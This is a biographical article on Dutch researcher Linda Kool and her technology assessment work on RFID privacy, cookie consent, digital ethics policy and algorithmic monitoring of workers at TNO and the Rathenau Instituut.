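# Linda Kool: career and technology assessment research at the Rathenau Instituut

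## Education, research at TNO and the move to the Rathenau Instituut (to 2012)

Linda Kool is a Dutch researcher who studies the social, ethical and political effects of digital technology. She coordinates research on the digital society at the Rathenau Instituut in The Hague, the Dutch public institute for technology assessment. Her staff profile there, *Linda Kool MSc MA*, lists subjects including AI, robotics, virtual assistants, surveillance technology, satellites and quantum computing. Before 2012 she worked at TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, on the social implications of information and communication technology (ICT). Two studies from those years, one on radio tags and one on cookies, deal with data collection that people can hardly see. She returned to this subject in a 2025 report on online tracking.

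### Technology assessment and the institute

Technology assessment is research on the social, ethical and political effects of a technology, meant to inform public debate and political decisions. The Rathenau Instituut, the Dutch institute for this research, grew out of a committee that the Minister for Science Policy appointed to map the opportunities and threats of microelectronics. Its chair was Gerhart Rathenau, a professor of experimental physics who had run Philips' physics laboratory in Eindhoven. According to the institute's *A lot can change in 35 years*, the committee mainly advised that society should prepare for the technology before it arrived. It wanted citizens to take part in the discussion and researchers to study the social significance of technology systematically.

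Heated disputes over nuclear energy and artificial reproduction made the advice more urgent. In 1986 the Minister of Education and Science set up the Netherlands Organisation for Technology Assessment, which was renamed after Rathenau in 1994.

The institute's task is to inform parliament and the public. It does research and organises public dialogue. According to ITAS, a German institute in the same field, it also mediates on request in conflicts between social groups, scientists and government. ITAS put the Rathenau Instituut's budget at about 5 million euros a year and its staff at about 50; the staff has since grown to about 60.

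A ministerial decree guarantees the Rathenau Instituut's autonomy, including its financial autonomy, although the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences administers it. According to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the European network of such institutes, the minister appoints board members whom the sitting members have nominated, in consultation with the Academy and the Scientific Council for Government Policy. The board then decides the work programme. Small teams do most of the research, according to EPTA's *The dutch Rathenau Instituut*. This helps explain why Kool is rarely the only named author of a report.

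### Education and first work at TNO

Kool studied Social Science Informatics, which combines computing with the social sciences, at the University of Amsterdam. She also studied European Studies of Society, Science and Technology at the universities of Maastricht and Oslo. That field examines how societies shape science and technology and are changed by them.

At TNO she worked in the ICT division in Delft. She co-wrote *RFID Technologies* (van Lieshout, Grossi et al., 2007), a ten-author report for the European Commission on radio frequency identification. She and her TNO colleague Marc van Lieshout used that assessment to write a shorter paper on privacy, which they developed around a summer school in Karlstad, Sweden, in August 2007.

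Radio frequency identification (RFID) is a way to identify objects at a distance. An RFID tag consists of a chip and a small antenna. A passive tag uses energy from the reader's radio signal to send back a unique number, and can be read from a few millimetres to a few metres away. An active tag has a battery that extends its range to up to about a hundred metres.

By 2007 these tags were in access badges, identity cards and pets, and Dutch public transport was about to adopt them for a national travel card. That year the Dutch railways won a Big Brother Award, a mock prize for privacy violations, for their plans for the card, and the Dutch public won one for not taking part in the debate.

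In *Privacy implications of RFID* (2008), van Lieshout and Kool distinguished three kinds of privacy and found that RFID affected all of them. A travel card reveals where its holder goes and with whom (informational or relational privacy). An access badge lets an employer locate people inside a building (spatial privacy). Implanted chips, which beach clubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam offered to guests, concern the body, although van Lieshout and Kool did not count a voluntary implant as a real intrusion.

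Their main difficulty was legal, and they explained it with a wristwatch. A tag in the watch holds a number that identifies the watch but not its owner. Once a shop assumes that the same person always wears the watch, the number identifies that person and becomes personal data under European law. The Article 29 Working Party, the EU's advisory body on data protection, held that any RFID number might become personal data in this way. Companies strongly opposed this view because it would bring every tag under privacy law.

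Van Lieshout and Kool then described five threats, building on earlier work by Sarah Spiekermann of the Humboldt University in Berlin. Two arise between the tag and the reader, where strangers can read a tag without permission and anyone with suitable readers can follow a person in real time. The other three arise in the databases behind the readers, where an organisation can combine data from many sources, use them for a new purpose, or build profiles of people.

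Van Lieshout and Kool used London's Oyster travel card to illustrate the threat of data being used for new purposes. The Metropolitan Police asked for travel data seven times in all of 2004, and 61 times in January 2006 alone, after the card had come into use. The police wanted to find suspects' social networks. Van Lieshout and Kool accepted that the requests had legal backing, but argued that a different design of the data system could have prevented this use.

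Van Lieshout and Kool did not want to stop RFID. Tags could keep hospitals from mixing up newborn babies and give people with Alzheimer's disease more freedom to move about. They thought that even the acceptability of tracking schoolchildren depended partly on how the organisers went about it. In one American trial, the company withdrew after parents protested. Van Lieshout and Kool attributed the failure to nobody having discussed the benefits and drawbacks with the parents.

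They compared law, self-regulation by companies, and technology as remedies. The law required informed consent, which is hard to obtain when tag readers may be anywhere and nobody can predict where a tag will turn up. They considered self-regulation appealing but insufficient. They preferred "privacy by design", which means building limits on data collection into a system from the start, to "end-of-pipe" solutions such as removing an antenna or switching off a tag afterwards. They expected the first large uses to be in public services such as transport, which they thought were a good place to try this approach. They also wanted enforcement, because companies had an interest in using the data for many purposes and were already leaving available encryption unused.

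Van Lieshout and Kool's argument about design is stronger than their evidence on public opinion. They wrote that European citizens found legal instruments insufficient, but their figures came from an open consultation by the European Commission in 2006. Almost 2,200 people and organisations chose to take part, about 15% of them from the RFID industry. Asked what would protect privacy, 67% picked technical means of disabling tags, 50% legislation and 15% self-regulation, with more than one answer allowed. These answers are weak support for the claim, because the respondents were self-selected and half of them chose legislation.

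They also used a Dutch survey of 2,000 people, in which 47% expressed concern about the data that RFID systems would collect and 25% did not. The Rathenau Instituut had run that survey with a consumers' organisation and an ICT association five years before Kool joined the institute.

### Cookies and informed consent

Doubt about consent came up again in a larger study, this time with data on what companies and users did. A cookie is a small file that a website saves on a visitor's computer. Some only store a language setting or the contents of a shopping basket. Others, often from third parties such as advertising networks, let a company recognise the same visitor on many sites, build a profile and choose advertisements to match.

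A 2002 European directive let companies place cookies if they informed users and gave them the right to refuse. A 2009 amendment required consent first and had to be written into national law by May 2011. The Netherlands was ahead because, since 2004, companies there had had to inform users and let them refuse before placing a cookie. The Dutch telecoms regulator OPTA could therefore learn about the new European rule from its own market. It commissioned research from TNO and the Institute for Information Law at the University of Amsterdam, whose researchers spent three months on it from November 2010.

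*A bite too big* (2011) combined a legal analysis, a survey of companies and focus groups. Kool wrote it with Arjanna van der Plas, also from TNO, and Nico van Eijk, Natali Helberger and Bart van der Sloot from the university. Kool is listed first, but this does not show that she led the study, since the TNO names come first and each group is in alphabetical order.

For the survey, the team or OPTA approached ten important companies in Dutch online advertising, and two trade associations passed the invitation to their members. The questionnaire was anonymous and stayed online for two weeks. Of the 79 people who started, 56 completed all the questions that applied to them. Many questions applied to far fewer people, because each answer determined which questions a respondent saw next.

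The best-known result is that nine of 17 respondents (53%) did not inform users about cookies, and the same number did not ask for consent. Four did ask for consent, and four left that question blank. The companies that asked relied on general forms of agreement, such as acceptance of the terms and conditions or a browser that let the cookie through. Four of 30 respondents also admitted to "respawning" cookies, or restoring them after the user had deleted them, which Dutch rules forbade.

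Kool and colleagues concluded that most of the surveyed companies were breaking the existing rules, and questioned whether the industry would obey the new ones. The survey of 17 companies gives only weak support for that conclusion when it comes to advertising. Eight of the companies used their data only for research or statistics, and five of those did not inform users. Of the other nine, four did not inform users, which is fewer than half. However, the duty to inform also covered statistical cookies.

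The questionnaire may also have missed some non-compliant respondents. Fourteen said that their cookies were used only to carry communication or deliver a service the user had requested, which would exempt them, so they skipped the questions on information and consent. Some of them then described purposes that included advertising. The survey is decent evidence that non-compliance was common in early 2011, but it doesn't reliably measure the rate.

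The focus groups addressed a dispute that the amendment had left open. Thirteen member states held that browser settings were enough to express consent. Most browsers accepted all cookies by default, so this position would have changed almost nothing in practice. It also assumed that people knew about the settings and could change them, so the team tested whether they could.

Twenty-six people came to TNO's laboratory in Delft, in four groups of mixed age, education and internet experience. They filled in questionnaires, read the cookie policies of popular Dutch sites, and tried to block cookies in a browser, delete stored ones and restore the original settings. All 26 had heard of cookies, and 14 said they knew what the word meant. Hardly anyone connected cookies with personalised advertising, which several thought was still in the future.

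All the participants said they knew a browser could block cookies, but only a few managed it without trouble. Most needed the written steps the researchers handed out after five minutes, and some needed help even then. "You feel like a system administrator," one said. Almost nobody could control Flash cookies, which the browser's own settings didn't cover. Some of the difficulty may have arisen because the laptops had only Microsoft's browser, and some participants may have used a different one at home.

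When one participant suggested the obvious alternative, that every site should ask permission on opening, the others objected that this would drive people mad.

Kool and colleagues described companies and users as worlds apart and suggested that further regulation might be necessary. They recommended treating cookies according to their risk, with light rules for those deleted when the browser closes and perhaps a time limit for those that stay. They also wanted clearer duties for each company in the advertising chain, because hardly any had agreed on who should inform the user.

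That September, the same five researchers drew a broader conclusion in *Online tracking*, an English paper for a conference in Budapest (Van Eijk, Helberger and colleagues, 2011). They argued that an opt-in rule did little in practice for privacy and that the debate should move from cookies to tracking itself. Their sample of 26 people was small for the claim that most users lack the skills to handle cookies, though American studies they cited had also found a poor understanding of cookies.

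Two survey figures differ between the English paper and the Dutch summary. The share of respondents obtaining advertising data through another party is 40% in the English version and 60% in the Dutch, and the Dutch count of 25 out of 42 supports the 60%. The number asking for consent is seven in the English version and four in the Dutch.

Later work strengthened the case against relying on consent. In *Privacybescherming online kan beter*, the privacy lawyer Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) cited behavioural studies and noted that internet users click "OK" on almost every request they see. He concluded that the law, which tried to enable people to choose for themselves, should give more attention to protecting them.

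The cookie study came out in August 2012 as a journal article, *Online tracking* (van Eijk, Helberger and colleagues), which still gave Kool's affiliation as TNO. She started at the Rathenau Instituut as a senior researcher that year.

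## Reports with Rinie van Est on robots, digitalisation and public values (2012–2018)

After joining the institute in 2012, Kool moved from studying individual technologies, such as tags and cookies, to broader studies of how digital technology changes society. She wrote many of these with Rinie van Est, a research coordinator at the institute who also taught at Eindhoven University of Technology. Van Est had studied applied physics and political science, and his dissertation compared the politics of wind energy in California and Denmark.

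Kool wrote the central report of these years, *Urgent Upgrade* (2017), with van Est, Jelte Timmer and Lambèr Royakkers. Timmer had studied social psychology and new media, and worked on face recognition and on technology that steers behaviour. Royakkers taught the ethics of technology at Eindhoven and had written a book on robots with van Est. Van Est supplied the report's idea of "technological citizenship", which holds that people should understand the technology around them and have a say in decisions about it. Kool is listed as first author, but the institute took responsibility for the findings.

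### Digital coaches and persuasion at work

Two years earlier, Kool, Timmer and van Est had studied e-coaches, apps that coach people to live more healthily, work more productively or save energy. In *Sincere support* (2015), a book they edited, they warned that nothing guaranteed that companies were developing these apps reliably and honestly, and they called for quality criteria.

Persuasive technology is designed to change what people do or think. Ethicists had proposed that users should know about the persuasion and consent to it. In a short conference paper, *Ethical Challenges in Emerging Applications of Persuasive Technology*, Timmer, Kool and van Est (2015) argued that this principle suits a person who chooses a running app, but is harder to apply when an employer or insurer provides the technology.

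One of their examples was the oil company BP, which gave its staff activity trackers and invited them to join a "Million Step Challenge". Participants earned points towards lower health insurance costs. Another example was Daimler's Fleetboard, which records how truck drivers drive and advises them on saving fuel. The fleet manager can use the same data to check on drivers' breaks and idle time, which drivers might not have agreed to when they agreed to save fuel.

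Timmer and colleagues sorted such cases by whether the user shares the provider's goal and whether the user can refuse. Persuasion turns into coercion when an employer requires the system and the worker does not share its goal. It can be hard to judge whether a user can refuse. BP's programme, for example, was voluntary, but colleagues and managers can put pressure on people to join. Timmer and colleagues also cited the critic Evgeny Morozov, who had asked whether someone on a tight budget can really turn down a cut in health costs.

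Smart homes and offices also raised a problem of consent, because people cannot easily consent to influence they do not notice. A sleep coach might dim the lights or put a message on the television, and experiments had shown that coloured light can influence people who are not consciously aware of it.

The paper advised against mandatory persuasion, or at least urged great caution, and called for openness and agreement about goals. Its argument is conceptual and based on published examples, without interviews with truck drivers or BP staff. Its remedies also depend on informed agreement, which the paper had shown to be fragile in the workplace.

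### Robots and jobs

Kool and van Est co-edited the institute's report on automation and employment, which the House of Representatives had requested. *Working on the robot society* (van Est and Kool, 2015) collects scientific views on the subject and has eight other contributors.

The report found that information technology makes labour more productive. Economists had long agreed that innovation does not reduce the number of jobs, but since 2010 that agreement had been weakening. Jobs for people with mid-level skills were under the most pressure. The technology also made it easier to move work abroad and to hire people on flexible terms. Even so, the Rathenau Instituut urged politicians to treat the robot society as a positive prospect. It advised them to invest in education and socially responsible innovation, and to consider how society shares the costs and benefits.

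One speaker before the House's committee on social affairs objected that the report barely covered employers, unions and labour relations. The gap was serious because employers and unions would do much of the bargaining over those costs and benefits. In a response letter, the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment promised good education, lifelong learning and retraining.

Kool and van Est also contributed to a study by the Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the Dutch government. The WRR (2015) found that robots were spreading more slowly than forecasters often predicted. It wanted employers, unions and scientists to help develop robots that make workers more productive, instead of trying to replace as many workers as possible.

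### The Senate's question

*Urgent Upgrade* began with a Senate debate in September 2014 on privacy and the oversight of the intelligence services. The previous year, a Dutch newspaper had reported on the services' methods, using documents from the American whistleblower Edward Snowden. Senator Arda Gerkens of the Socialist Party tabled a motion, co-signed by senators from five other parties, asking the government to have the institute explore whether a committee should advise on the ethical aspects of digitalisation. The motion referred to the Internet of Things, the growing network of everyday objects that exchange data online. A year later, the Ministry of the Interior gave the institute the assignment.

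Kool and colleagues read the motion as expressing a deeper worry that Dutch laws and institutions could not cope with new technologies. They therefore asked which technologies would shape society in the coming years, which ethical problems these would raise, and who in the Netherlands was dealing with each problem.

They chose eight fields of technology. Robotics and the Internet of Things digitalise the material world, while biometrics and persuasive technology digitalise bodies and behaviour. Digital platforms change social and economic life, as do virtual and augmented reality, which the report grouped with social media. The last two fields, artificial intelligence and the combination of big data and algorithms, process the data that the others collect.

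The report's main idea about these technologies is that they form a loop. A smart home, for example, measures the temperature, analyses what the occupants like, adjusts the heating and measures again. Earlier digital systems mostly collected data, so public debate had centred on privacy. Systems that also analyse people and act on the results can discriminate against them or steer their choices. Privacy law was not written to address all of these harms.

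To find the ethical problems, the team searched Google Scholar, Scirus and the Dutch catalogue PiCarta, mainly for work published since 2010. They combined the name of each technology with words such as "ethics", "moral" and "normativity". They described the problems that seemed most urgent in this literature and illustrated some with news stories. A shorter journal version of this part followed in 2018. The method is good at finding problems scholars have already noticed, but not at showing how often they occur.

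To find out who was dealing with what, the team studied documents up to October 2016 and consulted 15 experts, including Gerkens and two campaigners from Privacy First. The table lists the seven public values that the report found under pressure and the supervision that existed at the time.

| Public value | Example of a problem | Supervision in 2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Privacy | Devices that record what happens at home | Data Protection Authority, with new powers and a larger budget |
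| Security | Hacked cars and pacemakers | National Cyber Security Centre and Cyber Security Council, which promoted digital security |
| Equal treatment | Profiles that put some groups at a disadvantage | Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, whose strategic plan did not yet cover digital technology |
| Balance of power | Dependence on a few large platforms | Authority for Consumers and Markets, which planned to examine how companies use personal data to gain dominance |
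| Autonomy | Hidden steering of people's choices | No dedicated supervisor; the National Ombudsman took complaints about government systems |
| Human dignity | Care robots that make patients feel like objects | No dedicated supervisor; the National Ombudsman took complaints about government systems |
| Control over technology | Automated decisions that nobody can explain | An advisory committee, for weapons only |

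### Biometrics as an example

Biometric systems recognise people by a physical feature such as a face, voice or fingerprint. Their effect on privacy depends on how they work, and some can protect it. At an airport e-gate, a camera compares the traveller's face with the picture stored in the passport, and the gate only has to check whether the two match. A wine shop could similarly use a fingerprint to confirm that a customer is over 18 without learning the customer's name.

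Other systems identify someone by comparing their face with a whole database. Researchers had identified a third of the students on one campus by combining face recognition with public Facebook data. A Russian app, FindFace, let users photograph a stranger and look for that person's social media profile. Some systems also read emotions from facial expressions, which threatens what Kool and colleagues called mental privacy, the ability to keep one's thoughts and feelings to oneself.

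Organisations may also use the data for new purposes, as the London police had done with travel card records. A Glasgow nightclub scanned its customers' fingerprints and said this would help to reduce the city's alcohol problems. It later emerged that the club used the scans to make the bouncers' work easier and to profile customers for profit.

Biometrics makes some kinds of identity fraud harder, because the user has to be physically present. But German hackers forged their defence minister's fingerprint from photographs, and people can't change a stolen fingerprint as they can a password.

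Errors raise concerns about dignity and equal treatment. An American motorist lost his licence because a face recognition system mistook him for someone else, and he needed ten days to prove who he was. About 2% of people have fingerprints that machines cannot read, for example because of old age or chemotherapy. A person whom a system wrongly marks as suspicious may have to prove their innocence, and may never learn that they were marked.

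In 2016, Dutch supervisory bodies covered these problems very unevenly. The Data Protection Authority could act on how a company stored and used facial data. Discrimination by a face recognition system was a matter for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which had not yet begun to work on digital technology. People who felt reduced to a data point had almost nowhere to complain, except to the ombudsman if the system belonged to the government.

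### Why the report advised against a committee

Kool and colleagues found that scholars had identified most of these problems and that advisory bodies, including the institute, had raised them with politicians. Few of them led to policy. Parliament mostly debated them after incidents, and ministries did not coordinate their work. Dutch campaign groups were active on privacy and security, but no established group was raising the effects of robots and AI on autonomy or dignity.

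The report concluded that the senators were right to worry but that a committee would not solve the problem, because ministries and companies might leave difficult questions to it and wait. The report also said that it had already done much of the groundwork a committee would normally do.

The argument about parking is reasonable, but the institute was not neutral, because a permanent committee on digital ethics would have done work close to its own. The authors did say that the institute was part of the system they were assessing, and an outside committee of six discussed their results.

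In place of a committee, they proposed that:

- ministries form a joint working group to develop a government-wide view and examine how to protect fundamental rights;
- supervisors study the new problems and agree on who handles what;
- government, companies and civil society sign a "Digitalisation Agreement", on the model of the Dutch Energy Agreement;
- the government start a national debate;
- both chambers of parliament discuss the subject regularly.

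In its detailed advice, the report suggested that the government write transparency requirements into its contracts for algorithms, so that supervisors could later check the systems. It also suggested that companies assess the ethical effects of a product during development, as some already did for privacy. The report questioned whether consent could protect people surrounded by dozens of connected devices, a conclusion Kool's cookie study had already reached about websites.

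### New rights for the Council of Europe

In the same year the institute produced a study for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), where national parliamentarians from Europe's main human rights organisation meet. Van Est and the researcher Joost Gerritsen wrote it "with the assistance of Linda Kool".

Van Est and Gerritsen (2017), in *Human rights in the robot age*, considered existing human rights a practical basis for regulating robots and AI, but proposed two additions. The first, a right not to be measured, analysed or coached, extended the concern about e-coaches from two years before. They presented it as a possible reading of the right to privacy. The second, a right to meaningful human contact, was mainly a response to robots in care, and they presented it as a possible reading of the right to family life. They asked the Council of Europe to clarify how far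 both existing rights go.

The Assembly's rapporteur, the French politician Jean-Yves Le Déaut, drew on the study for his proposals, and the Assembly unanimously adopted an amended version in April 2017. PACE's *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017) proposed guidelines on recognising new rights, including the ability to refuse profiling, location tracking and the influence of a "coach". It limited the right to human contact to the care of elderly and disabled people, who should be able to choose a person over a robot.

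The study therefore clearly influenced the text, but the text created no rights because it was a recommendation to the Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments. In its comments on the recommendation, the Council of Europe's steering committee for human rights pointed to a conference that October as an opportunity to debate the difficulties facing lawmakers.

### What had changed by 2018

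In *Directed digitalisation* (2018), Kool, Elma Dujso and van Est followed up on *Urgent Upgrade* by reviewing developments from January 2017 to June 2018. They found that the Dutch system had improved. On privacy and security, the government had moved from making policy to carrying it out. Several supervisors had gained powers or money. In June 2018 the cabinet published a national digitalisation strategy that included fundamental rights and ethics. In mid-2018 ministries also began to consult one another on the social and ethical aspects, which resembled the first recommendation of 2017.

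It is hard to say how much of this was due to *Urgent Upgrade*. In the 2018 report, the institute said that government and others had started to act on *Urgent Upgrade*'s message, but it was judging its own influence. Much of the progress on privacy was due to the General Data Protection Regulation, which the European Union adopted in 2016, before *Urgent Upgrade* appeared, and which the Netherlands had to apply from May 2018.

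Progress was slower where no such law existed. Politicians were discussing the transparency of algorithms and the protection of democracy, but had not made policy on them. The same was largely true of discrimination, exclusion and loss of autonomy. Face recognition, which *Urgent Upgrade* had covered at length, was barely on the political agenda.

Kool and colleagues recommended five actions. Innovators should start from public values instead of considering them at the end. The government should draw up a single agenda and action plan for the ethical side of digitalisation, and keep investing in supervisors. Companies should anticipate the effects of their products and put their duty to respect human rights into practice. Citizens should be informed and have a say, though the researchers warned that not everyone can or wants to take part.

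The cabinet's strategy and the consultation between ministries came before these five actions, so neither can have been a response to them. The strategy was a partial step towards the single agenda, but Kool and colleagues still found no link between innovation policy and social problems. They wanted the government to use its 2019 Digital Summit for more than presenting progress.

### Values that are hard to enforce

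A weakness of the public values approach is that calling something a public value draws attention to it but does not specify what a company must do or when a supervisor should act. The institute's own findings show this. Privacy and equal treatment appear in treaties and national law, so a citizen can go to court over them. Those texts do not name autonomy, control over technology or a fair balance of power, although one can derive these values from other rights. They were largely the values with the weakest supervision in 2016.

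The proposed answer was to create the missing mechanisms through ethical assessments, contract terms and codes of conduct. This is a fair reply to the charge of vagueness, but it is less convincing on enforcement, because a code of conduct depends heavily on the companies that write it. Van Lieshout and Kool had already found self-regulation insufficient in 2008.

The seven values can also conflict, and listing them does not settle which should prevail. *Urgent Upgrade* discussed devices that stop a car from exceeding the speed limit. Experts estimated that making them compulsory would reduce road deaths in Europe by 20%, when nearly 26,000 people a year were dying. The report acknowledged the loss of autonomy, suggested that the lives saved could justify it, and left the choice to politicians. That is defensible for a body whose task is to inform parliament, but it leaves officials with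 the hardest part, which is deciding which value should prevail.

By 2022 the cabinet had put public values at the centre of its digital policy. The Rathenau Instituut's *Digitalisering in dienst van de samenleving* (2022), a short advisory message to parliament ahead of a debate, focused on how to apply them in practice. It recommended that the government check whether digital innovations in the public sector were effective and invest in public bodies' ability to weigh public values.

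## Research on AI at work and in government, and the role of coordinator (from 2019)

By 2021 Kool had become a research coordinator, the institute's title for a senior staff member who directs a group of research projects. Van Est and Kool's 2021 essay *De coronapandemie en de noodzaak van waardevol digitaliseren* describes her as coordinator of the Digital Society theme and van Est as coordinator of the Smart Society theme. Digital society was one of four themes in the work programme for 2021 and 2022, according to the Rathenau Instituut's *Annual Report 2021*.

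Kool's colleague Mariëtte van Huijstee also coordinates research on digitalisation, focusing on the power of large platform companies. Her Rathenau Instituut staff profile, *Dr. Mariëtte van Huijstee*, describes the job as leading a team of researchers and finding ways to make their results useful to policymakers and clear to a wider audience. The institute's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), gives Kool, van Huijstee and van Est the title of research coordinator. That year, van Huijstee joined a round table in the House of Representatives on the government's dependence on foreign technology.

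In November 2021 Kool spoke at Immersive Tech Week in Amsterdam about virtual reality and speech technology, which can copy and alter a person's movements, voice and facial expressions. She asked how people can keep control over these digital bodies. That year she was also the first of eleven authors on *De stand van digitaal Nederland* (Kool, Hamer and colleagues, 2021), a report meant to inform the cabinet and parliament about their choices in digital policy.

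### Tools that measure workers

In 2015 the institute advised the House on how automation might affect the number of jobs. In 2019 the House's Social Affairs and Employment Committee asked about the quality of jobs, and in particular what happens when organisations use data and algorithms to track their workers.

Das, de Jong and Kool based *Valued at work* (2020) on a literature review, interviews and a legal analysis by Joost Gerritsen, who had written the human rights study with van Est. The team worked on it from June 2019 to March 2020. They interviewed technology vendors, employers, academics, trade unions, an employers' association and a gig platform. Some organisations said they were working on monitoring but did not want to take part. The study describes a selection of American and Dutch tools but does not estimate how many Dutch organisations use them.

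Das and colleagues sorted the tools by purpose: planning and hiring staff, managing them, and supporting their health and development.

Some hiring tools screen CVs. Simple ones look for fixed requirements, such as a driving licence. Applicants learned to fool some of them by adding words like "Oxford" in white type, which the software reads but people don't see. Other tools analyse video interviews in which every applicant answers the same questions. The software scores word choice, sentence structure, intonation and facial expression, then ranks the applicants.

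Unilever also used games to select management trainees. In one, the applicant inflates a virtual balloon and earns five cents with every breath, but loses everything if the balloon bursts. The game is meant to measure how much risk the applicant will take. Out of about a hundred applicants, six reached the assessment centre, where someone looked at their CVs for the first time.

Management tools record where workers are and what they do, through cameras, phones, keystrokes or fingerprints. The Dutch department store HEMA had staff log in to the tills with a fingerprint until January 2020, when it stopped because the practice broke new privacy rules. Some software also does much of a supervisor's work, which is known as "algorithmic management". Uber's app, for example, assigns drivers their passengers, routes and fares, and bars drivers whose average customer rating falls too low.

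The support tools seem more benign. Rabobank, a Dutch bank, tried a Microsoft service that analyses email and calendar data. Employees who sent an email after six in the evening for the third day in a row got a question about their work-life balance. Managers could not see these data. Das and colleagues worried that such advice gradually makes workers responsible for a workload the organisation created.

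Employers took an interest in their workers' private habits long before the software existed. In 1914 Ford doubled wages on condition that workers lived soberly and kept their homes clean, and sent inspectors unannounced to check. Das and colleagues used this history to argue that monitoring has always been part of employment, and that unions and governments have repeatedly had to limit it. They saw three changes: organisations could now collect far more intimate data, algorithms could draw conclusions from them, and outside vendors often also held the data.

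### Whether the tools work

Das and colleagues cited two recent research reviews showing that software can track facial expressions but that nobody can reliably infer an emotion or a personality from them. A hiring system that scores applicants on their expressions therefore has little scientific basis, however accurately it records them.

Predictions about individual employees also did badly. Dirk Jonker of Crunchr, a Dutch company that sells personnel analysis software, described a competitor that claimed to predict with 95% confidence which employees would leave. Jonker thought this impossible. Crunchr's own research with Delft University of Technology suggested that about 30% accuracy was the best one could expect. This is one vendor's account of a rival, and the figures may not be comparable, since the interview does not explain how either company calculated them. But Jonker had no obvious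 commercial reason to play down what such software can do.

Many other selection tools learn from an organisation's most successful employees and then look for applicants who resemble them, which creates a problem that better software would not remove. If managers have long promoted men, the software learns to prefer men. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm because it could not get rid of discrimination against women. Even a system that recruits more women and ethnic minorities may keep choosing one type of personality. The selection psychologist Annemarie Hiemstra of Erasmus University, who called the market for these tools "a kind of Wild West", told the researchers that it is hard to say who an organisation's most successful employee is.

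However, studies have repeatedly found that human recruiters are less likely to hire applicants with a migration background than others with the same CV. Unilever said that its digital procedure had given it a more diverse workforce. Das and colleagues reported this fairly. Their evidence shows that vendors had seldom proved their claims, which matters a great deal when the result decides whether someone gets a job. It does not show that the tools choose worse than recruiters do.

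They found no evidence yet that digital feedback from wellness apps changes behaviour in the long term. For this they relied on a 2014 study of e-coaching that Kool had co-written.

The failures of algorithmic management were more mundane. The Uber app told a journalist working as a driver that he had reached a railway station while he was still on the motorway above it. A postal worker could not follow her prescribed route because her loaded bicycle did not fit through an alley. These are anecdotes, and a human supervisor with a map could have made the same mistakes. The call centre example is more telling, because if a manager counts each employee's calls, employees have a reason to keep them short, which can leave employees stressed and customers dissatisfied.

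This example supports the main argument of *Valued at work*, that organisations measure what is easy to count and then begin to treat it as the whole job. Helping a colleague or taking time to understand a customer may go unrecorded, and employees may eventually stop doing these things. Das and colleagues concluded that organisations trying to get the most value out of work risked reducing that value. The argument is plausible and has a long history in management research, but the interviews could not show how often this happens in the Netherlands.

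Jurriën Hamer and Kool also wrote a newspaper opinion piece on the subject. It is on the reading list of *Willen we de werkvloer digitaal monitoren?*, a short paper on workplace monitoring. In translation, its title is a claim that we are too quick to think computers that keep watch can do it better.

### The advice and the minister's reply

Based on these findings, the institute recommended that employers, unions, platforms, workers and vendors discuss which uses of data are acceptable. It also recommended quality requirements for the tools, above all in recruitment. A professional association of personnel managers had just introduced a code requiring recruitment algorithms to be transparent and validated, meaning shown to measure what they are supposed to measure. But the code did not explain how to validate them, and it was unclear who would check.

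The institute's legal recommendations were mainly to explain and enforce existing law. European privacy law already applied at work, but employers could not always tell what it required. Consent was one unclear point, because employees may not feel free to refuse their boss. The institute suggested that the Data Protection Authority and the labour inspectorate jointly clarify which health data employers need to keep the workplace safe. It also pointed out that the legal duty to behave as a "good employer" does not cover freelancers and platform workers. France had recently given platforms a social responsibility towards such workers, and the institute thought the Netherlands could look into doing the same.

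The pandemic made the subject more pressing within months. As people worked from home, unions reported a sharp rise in monitoring, and in March 2021 five members of the House from four parties asked the government about it. In its answers, the government cited *Valued at work* and noted that the Data Protection Authority had received more complaints about digital monitoring since the pandemic began (House of Representatives, 2021).

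A full response followed in June 2021, at the request of a Socialist Party member. In the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment's *Brief van de minister van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2021), the minister agreed that the tools could harm workers through discrimination, stress and loss of privacy, and supported a public debate. The labour inspectorate would use the findings in its risk analyses. But the minister considered the legal framework sufficient. Privacy law and the Working Conditions Act already applied, and a bill against discrimination in recruitment was before the House.

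The bill would have partly addressed the institute's concern by requiring employers to make sure, as far as they reasonably could, that an automated hiring system did not discriminate. The minister counted the bill as law, but it had not yet passed because the House had set it aside after the cabinet resigned.

The letter was more specific about health data and gave a useful answer to one of the institute's questions. No law obliges employers to process health data to promote a healthy lifestyle, so they cannot use such a duty to justify collecting it. An employer may give an employee a smartwatch as a present, provided the employee is free not to use it and owes nothing in return. The minister left the quality of hiring tools largely to employers and unions, who could draw up guidance and codes of conduct. This did little about the problem the institute had identified, that nobody was clearly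 responsible for checking compliance with such a code.

Kool returned to the subject with TNO, her former employer, in *Eigen ritme of algoritme?* (Das, Zoomer et al., 2024), a study of algorithmic management outside the platform economy. According to the trade publication Computable, she and her five co-authors found that more traditional organisations were increasingly using elements of algorithmic management to direct and check staff, though apparently in less extreme forms than the platforms. They expected further growth because the savings for employers can be large. The effect on the quality of work was still unclear, and the Netherlands still lacked figures on how widespread the practice was, which *Valued at work* had not set out to collect four years earlier.

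### The pandemic and "old reflexes"

Van Est and Kool signed their 2021 essay on the pandemic as individuals, with their positions in footnotes. The essay is therefore better evidence of Kool's own views than a report by a large team, although van Est co-wrote it.

Van Est and Kool began with three trends. The economy and society depended more and more on digital technology. Large technology companies kept gaining influence because almost every business, school and public body had to deal with them. Companies, governments and individuals wanted ever more data, from workers' keystrokes to people's eye movements.

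They thought a change in the public debate was even more important. For years, scientists, politicians and journalists had mostly assumed that digital progress would bring social progress by itself. After the Snowden revelations, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and repeated data leaks, many people no longer believed this. Politicians had begun to accept that government should shape digitalisation around public values.

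In van Est and Kool's view, the pandemic showed how shallow this change was, because under pressure the government went back to treating technology as a quick fix. In April 2020 the cabinet presented a contact-tracing app as an important step out of the crisis. During the first weeks the developers considered technology, privacy and security, but not the wider social and legal context. After heavy criticism the Ministry of Health organised the work better. Questions remained about whether the country had enough testing capacity for the app to be useful, and whether its benefits justified the consequences for citizens. European governments also missed the chance to make binding agreements with Google and Apple, whose systems the apps depended on. The same discussion began again over the app people used to prove they had tested negative or been vaccinated.

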